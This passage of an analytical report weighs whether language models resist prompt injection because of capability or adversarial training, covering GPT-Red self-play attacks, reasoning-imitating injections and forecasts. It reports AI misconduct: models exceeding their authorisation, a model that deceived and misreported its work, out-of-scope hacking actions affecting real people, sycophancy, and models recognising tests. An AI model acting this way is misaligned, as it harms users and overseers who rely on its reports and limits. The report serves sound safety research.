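3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives −0.940 to +0.299.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1).

The interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74, where capability would account for more than half of the variation in robustness, to about +0.29, where more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. It includes zero, so there may be no relationship at all. If the true correlation is around −0.31, it would take about 41 models to get an interval that excludes zero.

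For *INFUSE*, the same method gives a range of −0.68 to +0.25, assuming the correlation covers the 16 models Nguyen and colleagues plotted. Their plot leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models in the study. Pooling the two correlations, which is crude because the tests and exams differ, still gives a range of −0.61 to +0.11.

### Why 13 models are fewer than 13 data points

Even these intervals are too narrow, because Fisher's method assumes that the models are independent. The 13 models in the Arena are from nine developers, with three from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Amazon. Models from one developer tend to share training data, methods and safety training. They also share weaknesses. In the 2025 competition, attacks carried over especially well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

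If Anthropic is good at building capable models and, separately, at training them to resist injection, its three models would combine high exam scores with low attack success rates. This would make the correlation more negative even if capability had no effect on robustness, and counting the models separately would treat one developer's practices as three pieces of evidence. In the extreme case, where models from the same developer are effectively copies, there are only nine data points, and the same correlation would have an interval of −0.81 to +0.45. The right interval is probably between this one and the one that counts every model separately.

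Comparisons between models can mislead. In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps to do ordinary tasks had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. But among runs of the same model, longer runs were no more likely to end in a successful attack, so the extra steps themselves don't seem to have made some models more vulnerable. Capability could likewise be correlated with robustness without affecting it.

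Comparing models from one developer avoids some of the differences in training. In the Arena, the more capable models within the Claude and Nova families were also more robust, but their training may have differed too.

The correlations may also understate the benefit of capability. All the models in the Arena were fairly capable, and a narrow range of capability makes any relationship harder to see. Most of them ran with thinking switched off, while their exam scores may come from tests with thinking on. Weak models also get some credit for robustness when they lack the ability to carry out the attacker's task.

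### Equally capable models that differ in robustness

Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless think that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Their main evidence is that models with similar exam scores can differ a lot in how often attacks against them succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, and both ran with thinking on, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

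That comparison is somewhat unfair to Gemini because Kimi, which can't process images, wasn't tested on the scenarios in which agents operate a graphical interface. Attacks on Gemini succeeded most often in those scenarios, at a rate of 16.2%. Excluding them would not close the gap, however, since attacks on Gemini also succeeded 8.9% of the time in the tool-use scenarios.

Other studies also show gaps in robustness between similarly capable models. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but their robustness differed substantially in the 2025 competition. On *INFUSE*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed the same share of ordinary tasks, but attacks succeeded more than three times as often against Flash-Lite.

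So something besides capability must matter a lot. Training against attacks is the obvious candidate, but developers don't publish enough about their training to confirm it from comparisons like these. Default reasoning settings and prompt format could also contribute. Studies that train one model in different ways provide stronger evidence.

### Training the same model further

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini extra training on conflicts between instructions. They kept the tasks simple so that the difficulty would lie in choosing which instruction to follow. For example, the system prompt might require a certain word in every answer, while an attacking model writes a user message to make GPT-5 Mini leave it out. The attacking model tests its drafts on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revises them before submitting one. A short program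 then checks whether GPT-5 Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction, and reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness, OpenAI's internal injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Attempts by human attackers that succeeded | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond score | 83% | 83% |
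| Score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam | 93% | 94% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

The human attackers could adapt, had a cash incentive, and made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33), yet they succeeded on only a third as many tasks. Since the exam scores hardly changed, greater capability can't explain the improvement. The training slightly lowered the quality of ordinary chat answers.

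The data Guo and colleagues used to train GPT-5 Mini included harmless requests that looked forbidden, which the model failed if it refused. When they left these requests out, average robustness rose slightly, to 95.7%. But the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, so a developer who looked only at robustness would have chosen the worse model.

Training can also help models handle conflicting instructions when there is no attacker. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a logic solver to work out which instructions should prevail in everyday conflicts, then trained models to prefer answers that followed those instructions. They report that the trained models handled conflicts better and performed competitively when there was no conflict.

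These studies show that training can make a model more robust without making it more capable. We can't tell from them how much of the improvement between commercial releases came from training, because those releases differ in many other ways.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, describes a much larger effort. GPT-Red is the attacking model whose injections OpenAI now uses in its system cards. The technical paper, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, says that training it took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. (Eric Wallace also led the 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy.)

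The method is self-play, in which an attacker and a varied group of defenders train at the same time. In outline, each round goes like this:

1. Software picks an ordinary task, a harmful goal, and one place that a real attacker might control, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on a defender, reads what happened and revises it.
3. Automated checks reject the final version if it changes anything that a real attacker couldn't reach.
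4. The defender does its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Each defender has to finish its task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. GPT-Red has to find new attacks once the defenders learn to resist the old ones. OpenAI used many defenders because early experiments with only one often produced an attacker that relied on a narrow set of tricks.

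The finished GPT-Red then wrote attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every release since GPT-5.3, while Wallace and colleagues date the first use to GPT-5.2. The difference matters a little because failures on OpenAI's connector test fell sharply with GPT-5.2. If the paper's date is right, that drop coincided with the first use of GPT-Red's attacks in training.

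An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct injection that imitates the target model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, the success rate against Sol was 0.05%.

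OpenAI also found no loss of general capability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, so Sol is unlikely to be safe merely because it does less. These results don't show that the training caused the whole improvement, because Sol is also a newer and more capable model than GPT-5.1. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

In the closest thing to such a comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks before submitting them, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Robustness to direct injections that weren't used in training improved fastest, and ended highest, when the defender trained against the self-play attacker. The defender started out the same each time, so the difference must come from the training.

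### An attacker that sets the exam

Much of the evidence for GPT-5.6's robustness comes from attacks by GPT-Red, which also supplied the attacks GPT-5.6 was trained on. A score of 0.05% on that test might mean that GPT-5.6 can recognise injections in general, or only that it has learned to recognise GPT-Red's style.

Wallace and colleagues tried to separate the effects of capability and training by withholding some material from training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld some datasets and all coding tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors and ambiguous cases account for some of the failures, but resistance was still far below the near-perfect result on direct injections. The training clearly carried over to unfamiliar tasks, though far from completely.

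GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the Arena, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. But those were fixed attacks developed against older models.

PromptArmor's outside test was less flattering. Indirect injections succeeded against Sol about nine times as often there as in OpenAI's own test with GPT-Red.

### Capability as an ingredient of training

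The case for training is strong, but there is also a good argument that capability matters. GPT-Red was built from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. A developer with only a weak model couldn't have built such a good attacker, and so couldn't have trained its next release as effectively.

There is some evidence that more capable models are better attackers. In a copy of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers with no special training and only one attempt, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red did best, succeeding in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Panfilov and colleagues also found that more capable models were better at jailbreaking others. Attack success was associated with high scores on the social science parts of their exam, perhaps because knowing about people helps with persuasion.

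However, capability isn't enough to make a good attacker. On ten tasks that required stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 got stuck on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, so its advantage came from its training.

More capable models may also gain more from each training example, as the larger classifiers did in Howe and colleagues' experiments. Wallace and colleagues hope these effects will reinforce each other in what they call a flywheel, where more robust models force the attacker to improve and the better attacker makes the next model more robust.

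This reply implies that the same amount of adversarial training might achieve more with a more capable model, but not that a developer who skipped the training would get the same robustness from capability alone. The more direct evidence that capability helps comes from the experiments in which models with no adversarial training for those tasks resisted planted instructions better when they reasoned for longer. But those models still needed a way to identify which instructions to ignore.

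### An experiment that would separate them

The cleanest test would vary capability and training independently. Nguyen and colleagues came close when they tested Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to resist injection. They compared two sizes with the Llama models they were built from, on the same 400 combinations of task and attack:

| | Ordinary Llama | With SecAlign training | Reduction |
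|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% | 55% |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% | 74% |

The training greatly reduced the attack success rate at both sizes. Size alone made little difference. The larger model did about four points worse than the smaller one without the training and about four points better with it, and either gap could be due to chance. The training seemed to help the larger model more, reducing its attack success rate by 22 points, compared with 14 for the smaller model. This fits the idea that more capable models learn more from the same training, but with 400 runs per model, the difference between the two reductions is only just distinguishable from chance.

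Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger model is based on Llama 3.3 while the smaller is based on Llama 3.1. The attacks were also fixed, and Meta-SecAlign did badly against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive ones. A better experiment would:

- Start with about five sizes of one model family, all with the same pretraining data and no safety training.
- Give copies of each size one of three kinds of training: ordinary instruction tuning; the same tuning plus attacks from a single attacker used for every size; or the same tuning plus attacks from an attacker built from a model of that size.
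- Repeat each kind of training at least three times, because luck in training can affect robustness as much as a large change in size.
- Test every model with people and software that had no part in the training, and let them adapt to each model for the same number of attempts.
- Check each model for inability and needless refusals, so that neither counts as robustness.

That would require 45 trained models. If attacks succeeded less often against larger models that had only ordinary tuning, capability would be improving robustness directly. If size made a difference only after training with the shared attacker, larger models would be benefiting more from the same training. If robustness rose faster with size when each model faced an attacker of its own size than with the shared attacker, better attackers would also be contributing. If size made no difference under any of the three conditions,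 the gains between releases would probably be due to training.

Researchers outside the large companies could run a modest version of this experiment, because Guo and colleagues released their training tasks and several families of open models come in a range of sizes. For the most capable models, only their developers can run it. The simplest way would be to make an extra copy of a new release without training it on the attacks, and give both copies to the same outside testers.

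## Projecting the trend to future models

Until someone runs that experiment, forecasters have to rely on comparisons between releases, which mix the effects of several causes. Their forecasts can still be useful if they are specific enough to be proven wrong, unlike "models will become more robust," which is compatible with almost any result.

### A worked forecast

How often would the adaptive attacker BrowseSafe-Adapt succeed against Claude Sonnet 5.5? The model is a convenient subject because it is already available, but published results for the attacker cover only its predecessor, Sonnet 5, against which it succeeded on 30.7% of tasks within 64 attempts.

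1. **Name the quantity.** The forecast is for the share of the same 1,024 tasks on which the attacker achieves its goal. A vaguer forecast would let the forecaster pick a flattering number later, since Sonnet 5's rate ranged from about 2% to 41% depending on the attack and the goal.

2. **Fix the attacker's effort.** The attacker gets 64 attempts, the same feedback and the same models to rewrite its text. Even an identical attacker may not test every model equally hard. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained against Claude models, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution when using its results to compare models. Comparing one Claude Sonnet with another reduces this problem.

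3. **Choose a comparison class.** PromptArmor's test included seven pairs of earlier and later models. Dividing each later attack success rate by the earlier one gives 0.19 for Gemini, 0.23 for GPT, 0.36 for Grok, 0.77 for Inkling, 0.84 for Qwen, 0.95 for GLM and 1.59 for Kimi. Applied to Sonnet 5's 30.7%, the median ratio predicts about 24%. The Gemini, GPT and Grok ratios predict 6% to 11%.

4. **Give a range.** Anthropic's record looks more like OpenAI's than Kimi's, which favours the lower predictions. But the ratios come from fixed attacks, and gains against those often shrink when the attacker adapts. A reasonable central estimate is 18%, with an 80% range of 7% to 35%. The top of the range allows for a new release that is less robust than the old one.

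5. **Say what would change the forecast.** A result below 7% would suggest that gains against fixed attacks carry over almost fully to adaptive ones. A result near 31% would suggest that they hardly carry over. If the attacker did much better with 640 attempts, some of the apparent gain would only be delay.

The range widens quickly for later releases. Applying the best ratio twice gives about 1%, and applying the worst twice gives 78%. Two extreme results in a row are unlikely, but a forecast several releases ahead still can't be very precise.

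Longer forecasts need a different comparison class, and the forecast can depend on which one is chosen. David C notes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and is now rare. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) instead compares prompt injection to online scams, which have never gone away. Scams seem the better match because SQL injection declined after engineers adopted a reliable way to separate data from commands, which current models lack.

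### How earlier predictions did

McKenzie and colleagues warned in 2023 that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones. They were right, though they only said what might happen. They also made a stronger prediction, that larger models would probably keep getting more susceptible to prompt injection. For commercial models this was mostly wrong, because larger models are more robust in most current families with suitable data.

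Their explanation, that the training was responsible, has held up better. Developers have since changed that training, so the models now on sale are not the ones that caused concern.

Wei and colleagues suggested that large enough models would learn to ignore distractions. Models from 2025 did recover on some of the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Models also recovered on prompt injection, but they had been trained to resist it. Among the Llama models in *INFUSE* that lacked this training, the larger one was no more robust. Wei and colleagues were right that the trend could reverse, but it is unclear whether size was the reason.

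Three more recent predictions are harder to score:

- In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved but that its defences could keep reducing the real-world risk. Its models have since become more robust in outside tests, though not immune. Those tests don't measure real-world risk, which also depends on how many attacks agents encounter.
- The same month, David C warned that a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection might follow if developers didn't design for prompt injection. Public records don't yet show one. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection first for language model applications in August 2026. But as Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports, it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone.
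- In April 2026, Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) predicted that attempted injections would soon grow in both scale and sophistication. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents. This fits the prediction about sophistication, but doesn't show how many attacks there are.

OWASP thinks the public count understates the risk because security teams work hard to stop injections, which leaves fewer clear-cut cases to report. That is plausible, and victims may also fail to notice a hijacking if the agent still finishes their task. But the count would also be low if few criminals had tried yet.

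None of these predictions came with a probability and a deadline. If they had, anyone could calculate a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that Sonnet 5.5 will do better than Sonnet 5 scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

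### How a projection can fail

On the Inverse Scaling Prize's Prompt Injection task, performance improved with scale among the smallest models, declined among the larger models in the contest, and partially recovered with PaLM. Extrapolating from either group of contest models alone would have missed the next change in direction.

More training against attacks doesn't guarantee steady improvement in robustness either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain many versions of the same attack, so its size doesn't reliably predict what a model will learn from it.

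The trend on OpenAI's retired connector test correctly projected GPT-5.6 Sol's performance against the test's old attacks, but not against new ones. The failure rate on that test fell more than tenfold twice in a row, to 0.2% for GPT-5.4. Continuing the trend would give Sol a failure rate of around 0.001%, and Sol did score 100%, which saturated the test. Yet attacks succeeded against Sol in a third of PromptArmor's cases.

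Very low rates also take a lot of testing to measure. If every attack in a test fails, the number of independent attacks n needed to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below p comes from

(1−p)^n = 0.05, or approximately n = 3/p.

That means about 300 attacks for a rate of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%. Reusing one template thousands of times wouldn't count, because the attempts wouldn't be independent.

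**Attackers improve too.** The jailbreaking experiments suggested that a better model may be little more robust if attackers upgrade as well. OpenAI says its automated attacker becomes more capable as its underlying models improve. Criminals can use better models in the same way, though they lack OpenAI's access to the target's private reasoning.

Better models can also make attacks cheaper. Google expects this to matter because attackers weigh costs against benefits. An attack is worth making if

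success rate × value of a success > cost of an attempt.

Suppose a successful attack is worth $500 and each attempt costs $1. At a success rate of 1%, the average attempt brings in $5. If a new model cuts the rate to 0.1%, the average attempt brings in only 50 cents, and a rational attacker gives up. But if automation then reduces the cost to 5 cents, the attack becomes profitable again. These figures are invented, but they show why a tenfold drop in the success rate needn't mean fewer attacks.

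### A lower rate but more hijackings

Suppose the share of untrusted items that hijack an agent falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the number of these items that agents read rises from 1 million to 100 million. Hijackings would rise tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000, even though each item is a tenth as likely to cause one.

In practice, most items contain no injection, so it helps to separate three quantities:

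hijackings = items read × share containing an injection × attack success rate.

An agent's task can affect how often it is hijacked far more than the choice of model does, because the share of inputs that contain injections varies enormously. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about 8 per million. By contrast, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites research that found hidden injections in about 1% of real résumés. If 1% of injections succeed, an agent would be hijacked an average of 0.08 times while reading a million random web pages and 100 times while reading a million résumés.

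The web figure is a lower bound, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known English phrases and their data may underrepresent social media and pages behind a login. But many of the 15,387 injections they found across all their sources weren't meant to harm users. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and only 13 were attempts to steal data. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found that hidden text addressed to AI mostly came from projects directing their own agents.

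Web injections are also repetitive and often old. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. About two thirds of the archived copies they checked of affected pages from a year earlier already contained an injection. Tests with fixed attacks may therefore be a fair guide for now to what a browsing agent usually encounters, but they will become a worse guide if criminals start revising their attacks.

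Google found that malicious injections on the public web increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, they would roughly triple in a year (1.32^4 ≈ 3.0), but this extrapolates from one three-month change. Most of the malicious injections Google found were also crude.

The growth in what agents read is harder to estimate. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), AI-related alerts to corporate security teams rose 685% from February to June 2026. This suggests that AI use at work is growing quickly, although 94.1% of the alerts were noise and companies can get more alerts just by monitoring more closely. The figure also doesn't measure how many untrusted documents agents read.

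We can still estimate how much more agents would have to read to cancel out the improvement in models. Suppose the attack success rate falls fourfold in a year, as it did between two OpenAI flagships on PromptArmor's test, while the share of items containing a malicious injection triples. Hijackings will then increase if the number of items agents read grows by more than a third. If the attack success rate instead falls fourfold twice in the year, that number would have to grow more than fivefold.

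Use seems very likely to grow by a third and could grow fivefold. Many customers also use cheaper or older models, which may not improve as much as the flagships. So the total number of hijackings will probably rise over the next year even if the best models keep improving. This is a low-confidence forecast because it relies on a short trend in web injections and an indirect measure of use.

The harm from hijackings could grow faster or slower than their number. A hijacked agent that can spend money can do more damage than one that only writes summaries. Excessive agency, which includes giving a model more permissions than it needs, rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking.

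### Can the failure rate reach zero?

David C doubts that prompt injection can be fully solved, because of how language models work. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has powers an attacker lacks and attackers may always be able to trick it into using them. OpenAI puts more weight on the attackers, who will keep adapting as scammers do. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that Google can't solve the problem once and leave it behind.

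*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) adds that an instruction may look normal and be wrong only because the user never authorised it. The researchers wrote pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause, with one version of each pair falsely claiming authority. They then ran two injection detectors on 8,400 emails, and the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

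This is good evidence against relying on such detectors, but weaker evidence that agents must fail, because the detectors saw only the email, whereas an agent also knows what the user asked for. But some cases may be impossible to settle from the available information. Suppose an agent receives 100 emails requesting payments that the user has supposedly approved, and one is fraudulent. If the agent can't tell which, it must either pay the thief or refuse 99 genuine requests. It could ask the user about every request, but then the user would have to do much of the agent's work.

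People who are more optimistic about training mostly expect it to make successful attacks very rare, not to eliminate them. OpenAI wants people to be able to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague", and even such colleagues sometimes fall for scams. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making the model less efficient at ordinary work, but gives no figures.

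System design offers a stronger guarantee about a narrower outcome. David C recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing, a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading the caterer's email could then summarise it but couldn't forward the user's inbox. If ordinary software enforces the rule correctly, the success rate for that theft is zero even when the model is completely fooled.

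The caterer could still get a limerick or a false statement into the summary. The rule also makes the assistant less useful, since a user who wants it to send the final numbers must approve that step or grant an exception. Design can rule out some harmful actions, but nobody has shown how to rule out wrong answers from a model that must read untrusted text. Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once people specify which failure they mean.

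A forecast should allow for a floor, and early data won't reveal whether there is one. Here are two invented projections that both start at 30%. In one, each release removes 70% of the failures. In the other, 2% of attacks always work, and each release removes 70% of the rest:

| Release | No floor | Floor of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 30% |
| Next | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Second | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Third | 0.8% | 2.8% |
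| Fourth | 0.2% | 2.2% |

After one release, the two rates would be hard to tell apart using a test with a few hundred attacks. By the fourth release, they differ about tenfold, but a test would show this only if it were still hard enough to produce failures.

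## Judging the claim that alignment problems solve themselves

People sometimes treat the falling success rate of prompt injection as evidence for a much bigger claim: that alignment problems solve themselves as AI improves. An alignment problem is any way in which an AI system fails to do what its developers and users intend. The argument has four premises:

1. Models resist planted instructions better with each generation.
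2. Whatever causes this improvement will continue.
3. The improvement holds under harder conditions than developers' routine tests.
4. Other alignment problems behave like this one.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a chance of 0.8^4, or about 41%. So a person can find every premise plausible and still have little reason to be confident in the conclusion. The chance that alignment problems solve themselves could be higher than 41%, since they might do so for some other reason.

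### What "solves itself" could mean

An optimist could have any of these in mind:

- Scale alone is enough. A developer trains a larger model in the same way as before, and the problem shrinks.
- Ordinary product work is enough. Developers fix the problem because customers complain or refuse to buy, just as they fix slow responses.
- Deliberate safety research is enough. The problem shrinks because people set out to study it, and it would have remained if they hadn't.

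A problem that needs deliberate research hardly solves itself, but it is easy to slip into this meaning because a chart of successive releases could look the same in all three cases. The cases lead to very different advice. Safety researchers can work on something else if scale is enough, but if the problem needs deliberate research, the chart reflects their work, and the improvement may stop if they leave it.

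There is little evidence that scale alone makes models more robust to prompt injection. The clearest gains came from training models on conflicting instructions and attacks. It is harder to say whether that training was product work or safety research. One test is whether a company that cared only about sales would have paid for it. OpenAI might well have paid for GPT-Red on that basis, since few people want an agent that can be tricked into sending their money to strangers. But OpenAI was also drawing on years of research into the instruction hierarchy, some of which began before agents could spend money.

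OpenAI doesn't credit scale either. Its *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra links the model's better resistance to jailbreaks to "new robustness safety training techniques". The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists alignment as a separate area of research alongside pretraining and reinforcement learning, although it also calls the model the "most intelligent and aligned" in the world, which could suggest that intelligence and alignment go together.

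### Defenders and critics

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments for the optimistic view. One is that a superintelligent system wouldn't fall for trivial tricks, so "adversarial robustness will be automatically solved by scaling". Another is that smarter AI will be more moral, because intelligent people tend to be more cooperative and cooperation is usually beneficial. The paper calls both arguments dubious and doesn't attribute either to a particular proponent. It is equally critical of intuitive arguments for the other side, such as the argument that attackers will always improve as fast as defenders.

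They do defend a narrower form of optimism. If a good measure of some safety property closely tracks general capability, they expect the property to improve in more capable models, and they advise safety researchers to choose problems that will persist. This optimism about scale applies only to properties that show this pattern, and they found that many don't. They reject the broad claim that alignment problems solve themselves outright, under the heading "Increasing capabilities does not improve safety".

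Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a cautious version of the argument from past generations. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason. But it also lists as a limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. His *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses an internal model that behaved so badly that OpenAI took it offline while building new safeguards. He praises the company's candour but adds, "Not that any of the behaviors or failures here are unexpected, exactly."

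### Only the models that developers release

The premise that each generation is more robust mostly holds for flagship models, but less so for cheap ones. It seems reasonable for an optimist to reply that a long-term trend doesn't need every release to improve, and that weaker developers can copy whatever works for the leaders. Kimi's bad result doesn't cancel the large gains at OpenAI and Google.

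But the public record covers only models that developers chose to release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or describing its work to the user, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some cases misreported what it had done.

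Here is OpenAI's recent record on going beyond what the user authorised, with the cancelled model included:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, without production safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Did so in 0% of cases on the same test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within scope; not released |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests; fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks |

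The released models alone show a huge improvement followed by a small one, but the record looks much less smooth with the cancelled model included. The rows don't all come from the same test, so they can't show exactly how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell back, if it did. They also concern overstepping rather than injection. But if developers also withhold models that do badly on injection tests, the releases would make progress look steadier than it is.

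The bad model in this episode never reached customers because people tested it and were willing to act on the result. That was a success, but making models more capable doesn't ensure that people will test them or act on what they find.

### Will the cause persist?

If capability causes the improvement, it should last as long as models keep getting better, but if commercial pressure causes it, whether it lasts depends on what customers notice and will pay for.

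Companies have a fairly strong commercial reason to fix prompt injection. A company whose agents leak customers' inboxes will lose business, and its rivals will publicize the leaks. The pressure should also grow as people give agents more to do. OpenAI gave up a planned flagship launch shortly before an expected stock market listing, which showed that a company under heavy commercial pressure can still put safety first.

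However, companies under similar pressure don't all make the same decision. In August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, OpenAI paused some model work after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. In September, both companies' chief executives joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, which suggests they didn't think competition was already producing enough safety.

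Commercial pressure can also make a problem worse. Customers dislike agents that give up or keep stopping to ask questions, so developers train agents to persist. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but was also willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions. The two changes may be unrelated, but an agent that works harder to get round obstacles could plausibly also work harder to get round restrictions its developer set.

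Flattery is a clearer example. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too agreeable. The company said the update had used a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. Paying more attention to what customers liked probably contributed to the failure.

So the premise is more likely to hold for failures that cost the customer money than for failures the customer enjoys or never discovers. Prompt injection is mostly in the first group.

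### Harder conditions

Adaptive attackers greatly reduced the apparent gains in injection robustness, though the best recent models kept some of their lead. An optimist can fairly say that this is what progress against a determined opponent looks like, and that most injections on the web are much cruder. Gains on other alignment problems raise the same question of whether they would hold under harder conditions, which might include real tools, a task that can't be completed honestly, or a model that doesn't know it is being tested.

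Claude Mythos 5 is a useful case because it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark when Anthropic released it. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the model's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

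With only 43 runs, the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The setting was also unusual, since few customers ask a model to break into a network with its safeguards off. But the result still shows that a model can be excellent at ignoring a stranger's instructions and still go too far in carrying out its user's.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If awareness grows with capability, a rising alignment score could partly reflect models getting better at recognising tests. Injection tests have this problem too, but it matters less there, because an agent that treats every suspicious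 email as a possible test will also refuse a real attacker's request to forward the inbox.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

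The distinction between robustness and inability applies here too. If today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe mainly because they aren't capable enough, that protection will disappear as they improve. Low risk for this reason is therefore no evidence that alignment problems solve themselves, and is arguably evidence against it. Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", although it said the evidence could still support "very low".

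The review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

The premise that other problems behave like injection is the easiest to test, because researchers have measured many of them. Ren and colleagues did this for the models of 2024:

1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
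2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best captured the differences between models. This single number, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer.
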